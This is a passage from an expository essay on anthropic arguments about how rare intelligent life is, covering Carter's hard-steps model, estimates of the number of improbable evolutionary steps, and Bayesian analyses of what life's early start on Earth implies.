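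Selection therefore removes the upper limit on the mean wait. Without selection, a single wait of 4 Gyr gave a range of 1.1 to 158 Gyr for the mean. With selection and the figures used here, means below about 1.5 Gyr are still hard to believe, because fewer than 2.5% of civilisations would then appear as late as ours. But no mean can be ruled out as too long, because even at the slowest rates one civilisation in six would appear as late as ours.

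### Rarity and arrival times

Suppose there are two galaxies full of planets like Earth. In one, the mean wait for intelligence is 100 Gyr, and about one planet in twenty produces it in time. In the other, the mean wait is a trillion Gyr, and one planet in 190 billion does. In both galaxies, civilisations appear on average about halfway through their planets' windows. An observer who knew only when their own species had appeared could not tell which galaxy they lived in. Knowing when other civilisations had appeared would help little, and the observer would have to count how many suitable planets had no civilisation.

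Four billion years is thus a poor guide to the mean wait. If the rate is slow, the length of the window determines the average time among successful planets. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, derived the general result that the expected arrival time depends on the length of the window and the number of improbable steps, but not on how improbable each step is. With one step, the expected time is half the window, and with several steps in sequence it is later.

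This argument assumes, as Carter states in the 2007 paper, that we should reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who exist. Some philosophers prefer a rule that also favours hypotheses that imply more observers. That rule would restore much of the support that fast rates lose when we account for selection.

Even if we accept the sampling rule and the conclusion that the mean wait is much longer than the window, intelligence need not be exceedingly rare. If the mean were ten times as long as the window, intelligence would arise on nearly one suitable planet in ten. In a galaxy with a million such planets, about 95,000 would produce a civilisation at some point. To get down to one civilisation in the Galaxy from a single step, Carter supposed a mean more than ten billion times the Sun's lifetime. He called a figure of that size "by no means implausible" given our ignorance of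 the rates. That is fair, but the date of our arrival adds no support for a figure that large.

### Is a near match improbable?

Carter's argument depends more than it seems to on the fourth premise, that the mean wait is unlikely to be close to the Sun's lifetime. If the mean wait were 4.4 Gyr, the probability density at our date would be 0.12 per Gyr, compared with 0.19 for the slowest rates. That ratio of 1.6 to 1 is very weak evidence against a near match, so we can dismiss one only if we thought it improbable before looking at the date. Carter set the near match aside in advance, to be reconsidered only if there were convincing evidence against both alternatives, and he admitted that his argument was not "absolutely watertight".

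The philosopher Patrick Wilson challenged this premise in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1994. One of his objections, as Livio (2018) recounts in *How Special Is the Solar System?*, is that Carter's options omit the possibility that the mean wait might be shorter than the Sun's lifetime but not much shorter. The table supports this objection. With a mean of 2 Gyr, intelligence would arise on 93% of suitable planets, and our arrival date would be only about three times less probable than at the slowest rates. Our late arrival is good evidence against very fast evolution, but weak evidence against intelligence arising on most suitable planets in the galaxy.

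Wilson was also right to argue that we cannot rule out a near match when we know nothing about the mean wait. If we knew the mean, we could say roughly when a typical case should occur, but we can infer little about the mean from a single case. Selection makes the problem worse by removing the upper limit on the mean.

His objection that the coincidence is too loose is less convincing. He argued that a match within a factor of two needs little explanation, and so gives us little reason to believe that the mean wait is very long. Ćirković and colleagues report a related point, that on Carter's reasoning we should not have appeared so long before the Sun's end. But with a single improbable step, arrival is equally likely at any time in the window, so Carter's hypothesis predicts no close match, and half of all civilisations would appear in the first half of the window. The looseness does limit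 the strength of the evidence. With Carter's own figures of 4 and 10 Gyr, the evidence favours a very long mean wait over a mean of 1 Gyr by a factor of only about 5, a third of what the shorter modern window gives.

Ćirković and colleagues add that coincidences between unrelated quantities are common. The cosmologist James Peebles noted in a textbook that the greatest luminosity per unit mass that a star can sustain is about the same as that of his own body. That example does little to weaken Carter's argument, because anyone who compares enough pairs of numbers will find a match, and Peebles could choose from all of physics. A coincidence in Carter's own paper is a bigger problem for the argument. He estimated how long mutations that selection neither favours nor opposes take to accumulate in mammals, and got a time comparable to the whole history of life on Earth. He called this "rather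 striking" and could think of no explanation for it, anthropic or otherwise. If he could leave that match unexplained, he can't rule out an unexplained match between the mean wait and the Sun's lifetime.

The premise also excludes only the middle of the range and gives no reason to prefer either side. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, applied it to the origin of life, arguing that the time chemistry needs to produce life should be either much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. He gave "life starts easily" a prior probability of about 1 and "life starts with difficulty" a prior close to 0, and concluded that life is not rare on planets like Earth. But these numbers are the chances that life starts on a planet if each hypothesis is true. He used them as the chances that the hypotheses themselves are true, which cannot be derived from the separate-clocks premise.

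Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, points out that Carter's premise in effect assumes a log-uniform prior on the mean wait. If the range covers many orders of magnitude, the order of magnitude that contains the Sun's lifetime gets only a small share of the probability.

The probability of a coincidence depends on the range of mean waits we allow. We can count a mean wait as a near match if it is within a factor of three of the 5.3 Gyr window, or between about 1.8 and 16 Gyr. For the bottom of the range we can use the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose, 10^−14 Gyr, which is roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide. If the top is 100 Gyr, the prior probability of a near match is 6%, which seems like the coincidence Carter had in mind. Our date then rules out nearly all the short means, which held most of the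 prior probability, and the probability of a near match rises to 44%. With a top of 1,000 Gyr it rises to only 26%, and with a top of a trillion Gyr it is 5%. These final probabilities depend mainly on how far beyond the Sun's lifetime we let the mean wait extend. The bottom of the range hardly affects them, because our date rules out very short means anyway.

The shape of the prior also matters. A prior uniform in the rate, instead of in the logarithm of the mean wait, would leave about two thirds of the probability on a near match after we account for our date, and only about 15% on anything longer. Few people would defend that prior, since it initially puts nearly all the probability on intelligence evolving almost at once. A prior uniform in the mean wait has the opposite fault, putting nearly all the probability on very long waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prefer the log-uniform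 prior partly because it is the same whether we describe the step by its rate or by its mean wait. That is a good reason to choose its shape, but we still have to set an upper limit on the mean wait.

Lacki considers a log-uniform prior on the probability that intelligence arises on a planet, without a modest lower limit. The observable universe has at most about e^(3×10^122) possible configurations, so one might let the probability run down to around one in that number. The prior chance that anyone else exists in the observable universe would then be about 10^−122. No discovery could overcome those odds, because it would always be more likely that the astronomer was hallucinating. A narrower range avoids this absurdity, but we have to choose it on other grounds, because the date of our arrival is almost equally probable for every mean wait above 100 Gyr.

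## The hard-steps model and how many steps it implies

Intelligence on Earth evolved through a series of innovations, including cells, nuclei, large bodies and large brains, and several of these steps may have been improbable. If only one step was improbable, a civilisation is equally likely to appear at any time while its planet is habitable, but if several were, it will usually appear late, as ours did. Carter and others have therefore used the timing of our appearance to estimate the number of improbable steps, and their estimates range from one to more than ten.

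A *hard step* is one that intelligence requires and whose mean waiting time is much longer than the time available. An *easy step* is also required, but its mean waiting time is much shorter than the time available. Carter compares the distinction to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. A few easy steps take so little time that we can leave them out. The basic model assumes that the hard steps happen in a fixed order, and that each has a constant chance per unit of time of happening once the previous one has happened.

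### The power law

The chance that a hard step with mean wait τ₁ happens by time t is very nearly t/τ₁. Suppose that a second hard step, with mean wait τ₂, must follow it. The first step is equally likely to come at any moment up to t, so on average it leaves half of t for the second. The chance that both happen by time t is therefore t/τ₁ multiplied by (t/2)/τ₂, or t²/(2τ₁τ₂). Each further step adds another factor of t. For n steps, the chance is

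P(t) = t^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The chance of finishing thus grows as the nth power of the time available. Twice the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step, and multiplies it by 32 if there are five. The chance itself can be minute. With five steps whose mean waits are each ten times the window, only one planet in 12 million would finish in time.

As with a single step, we divide by the chance of finishing before the window closes at T. All the mean waits cancel, and the share of successful planets that have finished by time t is

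(t/T)^n

With five hard steps, 97% of civilisations appear in the second half of the window.

The average dates of the earlier steps also don't depend on the mean waits. A hard step has nearly the same small chance of happening in every million years of the window, so on planets where all n steps happen, every possible set of dates is about equally probable. The dates behave like n numbers picked at random between 0 and T and then put in order. They divide the window into n + 1 intervals, including the time left after the last step, each with an average length of T/(n + 1). Step r therefore falls on average at rT/(n + 1). With five steps and a window of 5.3 Gyr, the average interval is 0.9 Gyr, and intelligence, the fifth step, appears on average at 4.4 Gyr.

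The economist Robin Hanson pointed out this even spacing in a 1998 manuscript. He imagined someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly every attempt fails. In the few that succeed, the third lock takes 0.20 hours on average and the last two take 0.24 hours each, which is also the average time left at the end. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

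### Counting the steps

If we assume that we arrived at the average time, we can solve for the number of steps. Setting t equal to nT/(n + 1) gives

n = t / (T − t)

which is the time elapsed divided by the time left. The table uses 4.4 Gyr for the time elapsed. Its last column lists every count that a conventional 5% test would allow, which means every count for which we are not among the earliest or latest 2.5% of civilisations.

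| Time left | Window | Count from the average | Counts the test allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Gyr | 4.9 Gyr | 8.8 | 1–34 |
| 0.9 Gyr | 5.3 Gyr | 4.9 | 1–19 |
| 1.8 Gyr | 6.2 Gyr | 2.4 | 1–10 |
| 5 Gyr | 9.4 Gyr | 0.9 | 1–4 |

Published estimates of the number of hard steps have changed with estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable. In 1983 Carter assumed that life could continue for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about another 5 Gyr, and concluded that there were one or two. By 2007 he had accepted Caldeira and Kasting's much shorter estimate, and he raised the number to five or six, with four to eight as the plausible range. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, assumed that Earth had been habitable for 4 Gyr and would remain so for 1 Gyr more. He put the number below ten, with a best guess of four. Lingam and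 Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, assumed that Earth became habitable half a billion years earlier than Watson had, and got 4.5, which they rounded up to five.

The count rose because climate modellers shortened their estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable, and it could fall again if those estimates lengthen. Carter wrote that two steps would be "a better bet" if 2 Gyr or more remained, and the longest recent estimates come close to that. Lingam and Loeb also get a count of about two if 2 Gyr remain. They suggest that five steps could still lie behind us if a sixth is yet to come, since the fifth of six steps would fall, on average, at about the time we appeared. However, the spacing formula applies only to planets that complete all six steps, and we have no evidence that Earth will be one of them. A future step also cannot have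 affected which planets have observers like us today.

The date we appeared is also weak evidence for any particular number of hard steps. If 0.9 Gyr are left, that date is 2.4 times as probable with five hard steps as with one. If 1.8 Gyr are left, it is only 1.3 times as probable. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 Gyr remaining, 21% of civilisations would appear at least as early as ours. Shulman and Bostrom cite this figure under a heading that suggests there were fewer than eight hard steps, but a 21% chance is no reason to reject seven, and the chance would be only slightly lower with eight.

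A second date narrows the range a little. Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, assumed that the origin of life was the first hard step and that it took 0.7 Gyr. He found that three to six steps fit best, but he could not exclude any number up to twelve. His upper limit is probably too low. For each number of steps, he calculated how probable each of the two dates would be, multiplied the two probabilities, and rejected the number if the product was below 5%. This test would reject the correct number about one time in five. The standard correction raises the limit to about sixteen.

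Waltham also showed that the count depends heavily on the dates. If life began within 0.2 Gyr and Earth has only 0.5 Gyr left, the best estimate rises to seven steps. If we accept no evidence of life before 1.9 Gya and allow another 1.5 Gyr of habitability, only two to four steps remain plausible. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated the count from each end of the window. The 1.1 Gyr left implied 3.9 steps, and the 0.4 Gyr that life took to appear implied 12.5. They settled on six as a cautious middle value, with a plausible range of three to twelve. The two results are compatible, because a single interval can be several times longer or shorter than the average, but for the same reason neither narrows the count much alone.

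### Too little time after us

Feoli and Rampone, in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?*, objected that any reasonable number of hard steps would leave too little time for life after us. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had proposed ten steps in 1986. On Carter's original figures, humans appeared 4 Gyr into a 10 Gyr window, with 6 Gyr remaining. With ten steps, the average time remaining would be only 0.9 Gyr, and only about one civilisation in 10,000 would appear as early as we did.

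One proposed solution is that if the same steps can occur on trillions of planets, the first civilisation may arise early and have a long future. That is true of the first one, but we have no reason to think ours was the first. A typical civilisation would still have an average of T/(n + 1) left, where T is the length of its planet's habitable period and n is the number of hard steps.

The shorter estimates of Earth's future offer a simpler answer to the objection. With 0.9 Gyr left, 16% of civilisations that needed ten hard steps would appear as early as ours, so our timing would be unremarkable. With 1.8 Gyr left, only 3% would, so the longer recent estimates bring back some of the difficulty if there were ten steps, but not if there were two or three.

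### Matching steps to the record

Hanson's even spacing suggests a further test. The dates of the hard steps should be scattered across the whole window, without bunching at one end, but it is difficult to decide which events count as hard steps.

Watson took his candidates from the "major transitions in evolution", a list that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published in 1995. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, repeated the test with slightly different dates. Seven steps fitted badly, because the first three (the enclosure of molecules in compartments, chromosomes, and cells with DNA) all came within 0.5 Gyr of the assumed start. In a seven-step model, the third step would come that early only 3% of the time. Counting those three as a single origin of life gave five steps and a good fit. McCabe and Lucas found that they could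 also keep all seven by moving the start back to about 6 Gya, but Earth did not exist then, so life would have had to begin elsewhere and travel here.

Mills and colleagues object to using this list at all. The major transitions are changes in how life stores information or combines individuals into larger units, and nobody compiled them as requirements for intelligence. The modern definition includes the evolution of colonies in the Portuguese man o' war, which was not part of human ancestry.

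Other authors have drawn up their own lists, and the table gives the dates, in Gya, that four of them use. Plastids are the parts of cells where plants and algae carry out photosynthesis.

| Candidate step | Carter, six steps | McCabe and Lucas, five steps | Lingam and Loeb, first list | Lingam and Loeb, second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Too early to date | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 3.5 | – | – | 2.7 |
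| Eukaryotes | 1.8–2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Plastids | – | – | 1.5 | – |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Complex multicellular life | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Humans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers behind the four lists consider them all a reasonable fit, although they disagree about the steps and the dates. Carter dates oxygen-releasing photosynthesis 0.8 Gyr earlier than Lingam and Loeb, who chose a date near the middle of a range of published estimates from 3.8 to 1.9 Gya. Carter reports gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 Gyr between his steps, which requires eukaryotes to be at least 2.2 Gyr old. If they appeared 1.8 Gya, the gap before them is 1.7 Gyr.

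Carter's two-step version shows how easily the list of hard steps can be changed to fit new evidence. The origin of life seemed a good first step when the oldest known life was about half as old as Earth. Then palaeontologists found much older fossils, which counted strongly against that choice. Carter pointed out that two steps would still work if the first was the origin of eukaryotes. A critic could fairly reply that with a dozen important events to choose from, one will nearly always fall close to the required date.

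Lingam and Loeb calculated that five steps should be about 0.9 Gyr apart, and chose their second list partly by looking for important transitions with about that spacing. They compared lists using a score that is zero if every step falls exactly at its median date under the model. The first list scored 0.068 and the second 0.029, so they called the second about twice as accurate. But random events rarely all fall at their medians, and histories produced by the five-step model itself would have a root-mean-square score of 0.13. Both lists are therefore more regular than a typical history with five hard steps, and the lower score is no reason to prefer the second.

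The same problem affects the most impressive match. Mills and colleagues surveyed the steps proposed in eight earlier publications. The five most popular were the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*, which are essentially the steps in Lingam and Loeb's second list. Using the oldest undisputed evidence for each step, they found an average gap of 0.84 Gyr between steps. This is close to the 0.9 Gyr the model predicts for a 5.3 Gyr window, and to the time left according to the 1992 estimate. Mills and colleagues reject the hard-steps model on other grounds, but accept that this spacing makes it more plausible.

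The average gap is less informative than it seems. Five events have four gaps, so the average is the time from the first event to the last, about 3.4 Gyr, divided by four, whichever three events fall in between. If biologists had favoured four steps, the average would have been 1.1 Gyr, and with eight it would have been 0.5 Gyr.

The individual gaps, which do depend on the middle events, are more even than the model predicts. Their standard deviation is 0.2 to 0.4 Gyr, whereas five hard steps in a 5.3 Gyr window should produce about 0.75 Gyr. The shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 Gyr. If we placed the three middle events at random between the first and the last, all four gaps would be at least 0.5 Gyr only about 7% of the time. This suggests that people have favoured well-spaced candidates, though it isn't strong evidence against hard steps. Mills and colleagues report that Hanson and Watson proposed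 rough even spacing as a criterion for identifying hard steps. If candidates are chosen this way, their spacing cannot count as a successful prediction of the model.

### Hard steps or merely slow ones

Even with a better-chosen list, steps that are slow but not hard can produce the same pattern. Suppose intelligence needs five steps, each with a mean wait of 1 Gyr. None is hard, since 1 Gyr is much shorter than the 5.3 Gyr window. Together they take 5 Gyr on average, and 61% of suitable planets would complete them in time. If we know when the last step happened, the other four dates are scattered at random before it, just as they would be with five hard steps. The spacing of the earlier steps therefore gives no evidence either way. The date of the last step favours hard steps, but only by 1.4 to 1.

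This is a small version of what Lingam and Loeb, following earlier work, call the "long fuse" model, in which a chain of likely steps leads slowly but almost inevitably to intelligence. Intelligence would be extremely rare if the five steps were hard, but would arise on most suitable planets if they were only slow. We can hardly tell from the dates of events in Earth's history which kind they were.

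Hanson would answer that the slow steps need a coincidence. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that without hard steps it would be remarkable for the intervals between the great changes in life's history to be similar to each other and to the time remaining. Five slow steps produce this pattern only if their mean waits all happen to be around 1 Gyr, which is also about the time Earth has left, whereas hard steps produce it with any mean waits that are long enough. But the argument for hard steps then depends on how improbable we thought such a coincidence was beforehand, which was also the weak point in Carter's original argument. The match with the time remaining is also looser if Earth has 1.8 Gyr left, twice the average gap.

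### Delays, single chances and cancer

Hanson and colleagues showed that the power law still holds if some steps work differently. They call the ordinary kind "try-try" steps, because evolution can keep trying as long as the planet is habitable. A delay, by contrast, is a process that takes a fixed time, such as the build-up of a gas in the air. It leaves less time for the hard steps and so lowers the count. If 2 Gyr of Earth's past was a delay, the hard steps had 2.4 Gyr instead of 4.4, and with 0.9 Gyr left the count falls from 4.9 to 2.7.

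A "try-once" step succeeds or fails immediately and cannot be retried. For example, life might settle permanently on one of several possible genetic systems, only some of which might allow complex organisms. If only one planet in a million passed this step, intelligence would be a million times rarer, but it would appear at the same times on the planets that passed. Such a step cannot be detected from timing, so even a timing-based count of zero hard steps would not show that intelligence is common.

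Some steps can also count as several. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach all at once. If the variety of each part grows steadily and new species combine the parts at random, the chance of one having all four grows as the fourth power of time. One event in the fossil record would then contribute four to n, so even if we knew n reliably, we could not infer from it how many separate events to look for.

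The model does not need a fixed sequence of steps either. The statistician David Aldous considered a branching tree of possible histories, where many processes compete at each point and the first to succeed determines what can happen next. According to *New Hard Steps Results* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's result about similar intervals also holds for such a tree. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) concludes that the objection about multiple pathways "has no force", but still calls the underlying theory "highly speculative". This settles only the question of timing, and the tree does not contradict Sagan's point that many pathways make intelligence more probable. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends the model to catastrophes that undo completed steps.

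Hanson and colleagues also point out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell becomes cancerous only after several mutations, typically six or seven but sometimes only two. Each mutation takes, on average, much longer than a human lifetime to occur in a given cell, so almost no cells become cancerous. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. In this analogy, a cell corresponds to a planet and the body to a galaxy with a vast number of planets.

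Case records have confirmed the power law for cancer, so the model describes at least one real biological process. Researchers can estimate how many mutations a cancer needs because they can compare many patients of different ages. If it needs six mutations, the chance of having developed it by age 60 is about 64 times the chance by age 30. For the evolution of intelligence, we have only Earth's history to study, and we are here to study it only because intelligence evolved.

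### Few hard steps in recent times

The spacing is more useful for limiting when hard steps could have happened. If they are scattered over billions of years, few can fall in any short period. Shulman and Bostrom used this to ask whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers could build an artificial equivalent. They are highly confident that our ancestors went through no more than one hard step after separating from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago.

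If there were five hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the other four fell within the past 6 million years is about half a percent. For the past 500 million years, which cover most of the evolution of animals with brains, the chance is 38%. In *Two Types of Future Filters* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thinks it unlikely that any great step has occurred in the last half billion years. That is too strong if human intelligence was a hard step, since observers who arise soon after the last step will always find it in their recent past.

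Shulman and Bostrom add that their limit does not cover dead ends. For example, nervous systems might evolve easily, but the first design to appear might prevent others from evolving. If few designs can lead to human-level intelligence, most planets will end up with one that can't, and the dates of evolutionary steps on planets where intelligence does evolve will not reveal this.

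## What life's early start shows

The origin of life from non-living chemistry, or *abiogenesis*, comes first on most lists of hard steps, yet it seems to have happened soon after Earth had oceans. This suggests that abiogenesis is easy, because probable events tend to happen sooner than improbable ones, but the evidence is weaker if intelligence can evolve only where life begins early. If intelligence takes about 4 Gyr to evolve once life exists, and a planet can support complex life for only 5.3 Gyr, life has to begin within the first 1.3 Gyr for intelligence to evolve. Every planet with astronomers would then have had an early start, even if life had begun on only one planet in a trillion.

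Since 2002, several researchers have tried to calculate how much evidence is left after allowing for this selection effect.

### An early win in the lottery

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common?*, compared the origin of life to winning a daily lottery whose odds nobody knows. Suppose we pick a gambler at random from those who have won at least once in 12 days, and he won within the first three. He had to win to be in the group, but he did not have to win early, so his early win is some evidence that the odds are good.

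For Earth, each "day" lasted 600 million years, the longest that life could have taken to appear according to their dates. Let q be the chance that life begins within one such period. Their main result assumes that life had to begin within two periods for us to be here. Among planets where it does, the share where it begins in the first period is

q / (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1 / (2 − q)

This share rises from one half when life is very improbable to 1 when it is certain, so Earth's early start can favour the view that life arises easily over the view that it rarely arises by at most 2 to 1. Yet Lineweaver and Davis concluded, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about 1 billion years.

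Most of that confidence came from their prior, which gave every value of q from 0 to 1 the same probability. That prior alone implies, with 95% confidence, that life arises within two periods on more than about 10% of planets. The evidence from Earth raised this lower limit only to 13%.

Lineweaver and Davis also denied that slow evolution selects for an early start, and repeated the point in *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*. If life had begun a billion years later, they argued, we would be dating an Earth a billion years older. This argument holds only if Earth stays habitable long enough. On Caldeira and Kasting's estimate, which Lineweaver and Davis cite elsewhere in the 2002 paper, a delay of more than 0.9 Gyr would have left no time for us. Lineweaver and Davis's limit of two periods allows for this in practice, since it gives life at most 1.2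 Gyr to begin.

### What the prior decides

In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), the statistician Brendon Brewer traced the 13% to the uniform prior. He pointed out that such a prior treats a chance between 49% and 51% as just as plausible as one between 0 and 2%. It almost rules out a chance as low as one in a million before any geological evidence is considered.

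Brewer used a log-uniform prior on the mean wait instead. He supposed that life began 0.25 Gyr after Earth became suitable for it and that we observe it at 4.3 Gyr. We could not have observed a start later than the present, so his likelihood has the same form as the one for a single step in Carter's argument, but is cut off at the present instead of at the end of the habitable window. It peaks at a mean wait of about 0.25 Gyr, then falls and levels off well above zero. With Brewer's figures, the peak is only about 6 times the likelihood of an arbitrarily long mean wait. Because his prior also has no upper limit on the mean wait, he could not state a confidence limit. Life might have begun only once in the universe, in which case our early start was lucky, "but not obscenely so", since the chance of a start that early would be about 6%.

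Spiegel and Turner reached a similar conclusion in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, accounting more carefully for the selection effect. They defined Δt₁ as the longest time life could have taken to appear, and Δt₂ as the time within which it had to appear for us to have evolved by now. If life starts very easily, it is certain to appear within Δt₁. If it starts with great difficulty, it is equally likely to appear at any point in Δt₂, so the chance that it appears within Δt₁ is Δt₁/Δt₂. The Bayes factor in favour of easy life is therefore Δt₂/Δt₁.

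That ratio depends heavily on how long evolution takes. On optimistic assumptions, life appeared within 0.2 Gyr when it could have taken up to 3 Gyr, so the ratio is 15. On conservative assumptions, life took up to 0.8 Gyr out of a possible 0.9 Gyr, so the ratio is 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

Even on the optimistic dates, Spiegel and Turner found a 12% chance that life arises at a rate below once per billion years. Their prior was log-uniform from 0.001 to 1,000 events per billion years. If its lower limit is instead 10^−22, low enough for life to have begun about once in the observable universe, that chance rises to roughly 40%.

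### Leaving the later rate free

Spiegel and Turner had to choose how long evolution needs after life begins, and tried 1, 2 and 3.1 Gyr. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) instead treated the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence as two random events in sequence, each with its own unknown rate, which must both happen within the habitable window T. He then compared the extreme cases, where each event is either very fast or very slow. Very fast evolution of intelligence is incompatible with the 4 Gyr it took on Earth, so the remaining cases are a fast or a slow origin of life, each followed by slow evolution of intelligence.

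We can get his result with a little geometry. Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest accepted evidence of life. Life began at some unknown point in that interval, so the time from life to intelligence is also uncertain by t.

If life is fast, intelligence is the only slow event and is equally likely to arise at any time in the window. The chance that it arises in the stretch of length t that matches Earth's record is t/T. If both events are slow, every pair of waits that adds up to less than T is equally probable. On a graph with one wait along each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2, and the pairs that match Earth's record fill a square of area t². The chance of a match is therefore 2t²/T². Dividing the first chance by the second gives the odds in favour of fast life:

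(t/T) / (2t²/T²) = T / (2t)

Kipping used T = 5.304 Gyr. If we date life from the Greenland structures, 0.7 Gyr after the first oceans, the odds are 5.304/1.4, or 3.8 to 1. In 2025 Kipping used the new date for LUCA, 4.2 Gya, which is 0.204 Gyr after the first oceans. That raised the odds to 5.304/0.408, or 13 to 1, which passed the threshold of 10 for strong evidence for the first time.

The formula holds only if the whole square fits inside the triangle, which requires Earth to have at least t left before its window closes. If less time is left, part of the square falls outside and a longer formula applies. The table gives the odds for four dates, and its last column shows the lowest odds across all possible future lifespans.

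| Earliest accepted evidence of life | Wait after first oceans | Odds with 0.9 Gyr left | Odds with 1.8 Gyr left | Lowest odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils, 3.465 Gya | 0.94 Gyr | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Greenland structures, 3.7 Gya | 0.70 Gyr | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Carbon in zircon, 4.1 Gya | 0.30 Gyr | 8.7 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| LUCA, 4.2 Gya | 0.20 Gyr | 13.0 | 15.2 | 11.3 |

So the odds depend heavily on the date of the earliest life and very little on the length of Earth's future. Kipping found that they would still be at least 10.4 to 1 even if an unknown civilisation had arisen 350 million years ago and left no trace.

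He calls these odds minimums because they rise if later evolution was faster than the extreme case assumes. But they are minimums only in his model, which treats all later evolution as one event. If later evolution required several hard steps, life would have to begin even earlier on the planets where all of them happen, and an early start would be less surprising even if life were improbable. The 2 in the formula is the number of slow events if life is one of them. With four hard steps after life, it becomes 5, and the odds for LUCA drop from 13 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

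The physicist Victor Flambaum had made this objection to Lineweaver and Davis two decades earlier, in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth"*. He argued that a rapid start fits a history with about ten crucial steps after life began, and tells us hardly anything about the probability of life itself. With ten later steps, Kipping's odds would fall to between 2 and 3 to 1. So anyone who accepts a long list of hard steps must also accept that life's early start is weak evidence.

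Kipping's model also assumes that the rate at which life could begin was constant throughout the window. Lineweaver and Davis had worried that the heavy impacts on the young Earth might have supplied chemical conditions that life needs. If so, life had to begin early or not at all. If the opportunity lasted only 0.5 Gyr, for example, the odds for LUCA would be little better than 2 to 1. Kipping replies that much of the change in Earth's environment since then would not have happened without life. That is a good answer for oxygen, but not for the decline in impacts, which life did not cause.

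### How both results can stand

Brewer found that the evidence does not rule out life being extremely rare, and Kipping found strong evidence that life starts quickly. These results are compatible because Kipping's Bayes factor compares only two extreme cases, while Brewer's posterior covers all possible rates at which life starts.

Kipping's 13 to 1 ratio gives a 93% probability that life starts quickly only if the fast and slow extremes were equally probable beforehand. With a log-uniform prior on the rate, LUCA's date leaves each order of magnitude at the slow end with one thirteenth the probability of each one at the fast end. If the prior covers three orders of magnitude at each end, the slow rates end up with about 7% of the probability. If it covers three fast ones and 22 slow ones, they end up with 36%, and with 39 slow ones they have half. The evidence also supports all very slow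 rates equally, so we can't use it to tell whether life would begin on one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a trillion.

There remained a disagreement about the likelihood itself. Brewer had cut off the possible dates for life's origin at the present, while Kipping cut them off at the end of the habitable window. In October 2026, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, showed that both are parts of one longer expression. Let λ be the rate at which life begins, N the number of habitable planets, t_a the time at which life began here and t_now the present. The likelihood, up to a constant, is the product of three factors:

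- 1 − e^(−NλT), the chance that life begins anywhere at all
- (1 − e^(−λt_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT)), the chance that it has begun by now on a planet where it begins within the window
- λe^(−λt_a) / (1 − e^(−λt_now)), the density for its beginning when it did, given that it has begun by now

Brewer's earlier formula is the third factor alone, and a simplified version of Kipping's is the second multiplied by the third. Neither is wrong, because they differ only in which facts they treat as background and which as evidence. Brewer's is appropriate if the choice of prior already allowed for the present date, and Kipping's if it did not.

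The choice makes a modest difference. In Brewer and colleagues' illustrative example, life began at 0.5 Gyr, the present is 4.5 Gyr and the window closes at 10 Gyr. With these figures, the best-fitting rate is favored over very slow rates by 3.3 to 1 on the first formula and 7.4 to 1 on the second. The new factor, for life beginning anywhere, excludes only rates so low that the universe would probably contain no life, which with a million habitable planets means rates below roughly 10^−7 per Gyr. Between that rate and about 0.1 per Gyr, the likelihood is nearly flat, so a universe in which only a handful of planets ever have life remains a real possibility. The derivation assumes that a planet has the same number of observers whenever its life began, which Brewer and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. If an early start tends to produce more observers, our own early start is even weaker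 evidence.

Baak and Snoek (2026) derive a similar limit in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*. They adopt Whitmire's argument that we should judge our existence, as evidence, by how probable it was before it happened. Since at least one civilisation exists, they infer with 95% confidence that the expected number in the observable universe is above 0.051. This limit too excludes only theories that make it unlikely for even one civilisation to exist.

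### How good is the date for LUCA?

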